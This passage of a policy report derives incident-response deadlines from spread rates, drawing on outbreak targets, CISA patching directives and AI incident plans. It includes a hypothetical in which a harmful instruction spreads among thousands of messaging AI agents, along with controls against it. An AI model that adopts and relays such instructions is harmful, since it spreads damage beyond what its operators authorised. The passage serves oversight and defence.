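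Of these reasons, only the incubation period has much to do with the speed of spread. People infected by the first patient often fall ill about one incubation period later, so detection within a week may come as the second group of cases appears. The rest of the target is based on existing guidance and past performance, not on a model of how far an outbreak grows in 15 days. In that time, cases that double every three days multiply 32-fold, while cases that double every two weeks slightly more than double, so one target can't keep both outbreaks below the same limit. The target's designers chose a single standard for all diseases to make health systems easier to assess and improve, so 7-1-7 is a measure of performance, not an estimate of how much delay is tolerable.

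Countries miss the full target at least half the time. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials picked the events, so they aren't a random sample. The Thai figures below come from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, the Cambodian figures from *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, and the last row from the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights*.

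| Events | Number | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, 12 countries | 109 | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |

Response is the weakest stage in two rows, while notification is weakest in Thailand and detection is weakest in Cambodia. The measured speed of response depends heavily on what counts as a response. In the five countries, officials took a first step within a day of notification in 80% of events, but needed a median of eight days to finish all seven steps. Some delays are outside officials' control. 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) names patients who wait before seeking care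 as the most widespread problem.

A target with a separate limit for each stage is harder to meet than any one of its limits. Multiplying Thailand's success rates for the three stages gives 52%, close to the 50% of events that met the full target. An overall limit of 15 days would be easier to meet, because quick detection could make up for slow notification. How far a disease has spread depends on the total time, however it is divided among the stages.

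Resolve to Save Lives later checked whether speed was linked to smaller outbreaks. Its *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025) covers 84 outbreaks in Uganda. Slow detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks, but the time to the first response had no significant link to any of these. Slow notification was associated with fewer cases, probably because officials report severe outbreaks faster. If they also respond to severe outbreaks faster, that could hide a real benefit from responding quickly.

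### Deadlines for fixing software flaws under attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* ordered federal civilian agencies to fix newer flaws in the catalogue within two weeks and older ones within six months. CISA pointed out that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. They were using 42% of those on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days.

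These figures are a good reason to fix the flaws in the catalogue first, which is how CISA used them, but a two-week limit doesn't follow from them. By then, attackers are already using more than half of the flaws they will ever use. For 42% of them, even a fix on the day after disclosure comes too late to prevent the first attack.

An agency only has to act before the first attack on its own machines, though, not the first attack anywhere in the world. Suppose attackers reach a given exposed machine at random, once in 100 days on average. The formula for random copying then gives a 13% chance of an attack within two weeks and a 3% chance within three days. An agency that accepts a 5% risk has about five days. CISA could estimate the real rate from the data it already buys from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks.

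CISA tightened its limits on 10 June 2026 with a new directive, BOD 26-04. CISA (2026) warned in the announcement that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four criteria that determine the new limits: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and how much control an attack gives. A flaw that meets three of the four generally has a limit of 72 hours, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. The least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies must follow the new limits by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services.

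The question about automation comes closest to a measure of spread, since a worm needs a flaw it can exploit without human help. But spread didn't determine the number of days. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency chose three days rather than 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that limit (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*).

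CISA had discussed the new limits with a few agencies and found that only 1% of flaws at one large agency would have a three-day deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* also quotes Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue. He expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right about the frequency, because at a rate of 1%, an agency that finds 10,000 flaws a year would face about two such deadlines a week. Beardsley's doubts fit recent performance. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

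Security companies disagree widely about how fast attackers now move. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) cites Mandiant's figures, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports Rapid7's, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a third estimate.

| Company | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
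|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

All three figures are falling, but a regulator could use them to justify any deadline from one that has already passed to one of almost three months. Mandiant's negative figure means that attacks now often begin before a fix is available. It is a mean, so a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. So far, AI-discovered flaws don't seem especially likely to lead to attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws.

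A deadline for installing a fix helps only if a fix exists. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that the three-day limit assumes a fix or another remedy is already available. The 2021 directive required agencies to take a machine off their network if they couldn't fix it in time. Under the new directive, removing a system from the internet can change its deadline. Agencies can therefore contain the danger before they repair the flaw.

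### From a rate of spread to a number of hours

Neither 7-1-7 nor CISA's limits came from a calculation of growth, but a regulator or company could make one in five steps.

1. Choose the harm and the largest amount of it that is acceptable.
2. Measure how fast it spreads, in past incidents or a closed test, and plan for a fast case rather than the average.
3. Calculate the tolerable delay with the formula for that pattern of harm.
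4. Subtract the time that detection really takes.
5. Divide what is left between notice, decision and action.

The faulty hosted model gives 10,000 harmful answers a day, so if 50,000 is the most anyone will accept, the tolerable delay is five days. Detection through users' reports takes two days, which leaves three. If the reports take another half-day to reach the team that can act, a legal deadline that starts then can be no longer than 60 hours. Returning to an earlier version takes about a day, as it did for OpenAI, so staff have 36 hours to decide. It makes sense to measure the action time first and give the decision whatever remains, because a hurried decision is more likely to be wrong.

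The acceptable amount of harm cannot be derived from measurements, and the deadline depends heavily on it. If the limit were 25,000 harmful answers, the tolerable delay would be two and a half days, and detection and notice would use all of it.

A deadline calculated from the average growth rate would have been far too late for the ChainDrop worm. The worm doubled every 26 minutes on average, so the formula gives five or six infected packages after 64 minutes, when npm began removing them. By then, the worm had actually entered groups of packages that account for nearly half of the final 444.

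### An example with no time left

In the earlier hypothetical, 10,000 AI agents each send 60 messages an hour, and 5% of recipients adopt a harmful instruction. Suppose the company running them wants the instruction to reach no more than 100 agents, and its staff review the agents' logs every two hours.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Average time from one agent to 100 | 92 minutes |
| The same for the fastest one in twenty outbreaks | 70 minutes |
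| Longest wait for the next review | 120 minutes |
| Left for notice, decision and action | −50 minutes |

In this case, the instruction would reach about 1,100 agents before anyone looked at the logs. A rule that gave staff half an hour from notice would be useless, because they could obey it and the spread would still exceed the limit more than tenfold. Even with an average wait of one hour, they would have only ten minutes for everything else.

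The company has to change the system instead. An automatic alarm at ten affected agents would leave 46 minutes, which is enough for a prepared team that can stop all the messages at once. Alternatively, the company could cap each agent at 23 messages an hour. A fast outbreak would then take three hours to reach 100 agents, leaving an hour after even the longest wait for a review. If neither is practical, a program has to pause the messages automatically, and people can decide afterwards whether to restart them. A useful rule for such a system would specify the alarm level, the message cap or the automatic pause, rather than a number of hours after notice.

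### Time targets, authority and rehearsals in AI incident plans

A calculated deadline is realistic only if somebody has the authority to act and has practised doing so. In *Deployment Corrections*, an early incident-response framework for AI developers, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to maintain response plans, and agree with customers beforehand that measures such as restricting access are allowed. With that agreement in place, developers don't have to argue about contracts while deciding how to respond.

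Some evidence from public health suggests that granting authority in advance saves time. Nigeria created a standing fund for outbreak investigations, and a study cited by Bochner and colleagues found that responses became faster. In the five countries that Bochner and colleagues studied themselves, it also helped when national governments released money and other resources quickly.

The time targets in AI plans are often vague or provisional. Anthropic promises early measures against the most severe jailbreaks but sets no limit on how long it may take to confirm their severity. The one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is a placeholder. Gruetzemacher's pre-set circuit-breakers avoid this problem for the fastest accidents.

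CISA's guidance for the new directive is more specific, although it covers software flaws rather than faulty models. According to Inside Privacy, the guidance's timetable starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue.

| Time since listing | Task |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Check whether the flaw needs the fastest response, and if so call in the team |
| 2–24 hours | Save evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, then install critical fixes |
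| 6–24 hours | Begin containment |
| 24–48 hours | Begin looking for signs of an intruder |
| 48–72 hours | Report the findings and recommend next steps |

An AI developer could adopt this format, but not necessarily these time limits. Under the guidance, responders coordinate containment with collecting evidence, partly to avoid alerting the attacker, which is sensible when the intruder is quiet. But a harm that doubles every 14 minutes would double about 26 times in the first six hours if nothing limited it, so containment would have to come first.

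Rehearsals can show how long it takes to decide and act, but a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successful drills in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. A team that meets its time limit in ten drills out of ten could still fail as often as 26% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need 59 successes in a row to show that it fails less than 5% of the time. Companies can rehearse small parts of the response that often, such as reaching the person on duty, but probably not a full shutdown.

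Real incidents can fill some of the gap. WHO encourages countries to use the 7-1-7 dates to review outbreaks of any size while they are still early (7-1-7 Alliance). If an AI company did the same for every minor fault, it would soon have far more measurements than it could get from major incidents.

### What nobody has recorded

Bochner and colleagues could find the slow stages because officials reconstructed separate dates for each event's start, detection, notification and early response steps. For a disease new to an area, the start date is the day the first known patient fell ill, which officials usually learn only later. AI incidents need the same kind of reconstruction, but in hours or minutes rather than days.

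For online content, outsiders can't follow a single post through all the stages. The EU's public database lacks the time of notice, and platforms' own reports usually give only combined figures for the time from notice to action. The dates in the database also need checking. Truong and colleagues discarded 2,949 TikTok entries because they gave 1 January 2000 as the creation date.

| Missing record | What it would make possible | Who could supply it |
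|---|---|---|
| Times of posting, notice, decision and removal for the same item | Separating slow detection from slow decisions | Platforms |
| Views at notice and at removal | Estimating what a shorter deadline would prevent | Platforms |
| Number of affected accounts or machines at several times | Measuring the growth rate | Model providers and software registries |
| Times of the first downloads of exposed files | Estimating the rate of copying | Hosting companies |
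| Near misses and false alarms | Setting alarm levels | AI developers |

View counts matter most for removal deadlines. Two platforms may both remove a post six hours after it appears, but one may have shown it to fifty people and the other to five million. Platforms could publish these counts in broad ranges without revealing what the post was or who wrote it.

Recorded detection times are also too short on average, because they leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet. A company with poor monitoring may find only the obvious faults quickly and so appear to have excellent detection. Staff can correct for this by planting harmless faults in a closed copy of the system and recording how long the monitoring takes to find each one, or that it never does.

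### Fixed hours or flexible wording

The argument for using words such as "expeditiously" instead of a fixed deadline is that no single number suits both X and YouTube, where attention fades at very different speeds. Speeds also change, and parliaments may need years to amend a number in a statute. CISA was able to cut its shortest standard limit from two weeks to three days in under five years by issuing a new directive. Companies may also treat a fixed limit as time they are free to use, which is why FedRAMP reminds cloud providers that CISA's limits are maximums and that they should work much faster.

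However, flexible wording is harder to enforce. Truong and colleagues point out that when the Digital Services Act replaced precise deadlines with general duties, it also moved away from time limits that authorities can enforce. Public health had a similar problem before the 7-1-7 target. Several groups had proposed ways to measure how quickly outbreaks were detected, but the 7-1-7 Alliance says that without a target, attempts to speed up detection remained "ad hoc and unsystematic".

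CISA's new directive offers a compromise: it sets fixed limits, but which one applies depends on the facts of each case. A law on harmful content could work similarly. The statute would require platforms to act expeditiously, and a regulator would publish limits based on how fast a post is gaining views at the time of notice. Suppose the regulator accepts 10,000 further views for a certain kind of content. A post gaining 1,000 views an hour would then have a deadline of ten hours, and one gaining 100,000 an hour would have six minutes. Six minutes is too short for a careful decision, so the platform would have to limit the post's visibility automatically until someone reviewed it.

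Platforms already have the view counts, and a regulator could check compliance afterwards from their records. Small companies would find it harder to plan their staffing than under a single fixed limit. People could also abuse the rule by buying fake views for a lawful post they wanted to suppress and then complaining about it. The platform would have to exclude views it had good reason to think were fake, and restore the post's visibility if the review found nothing wrong.
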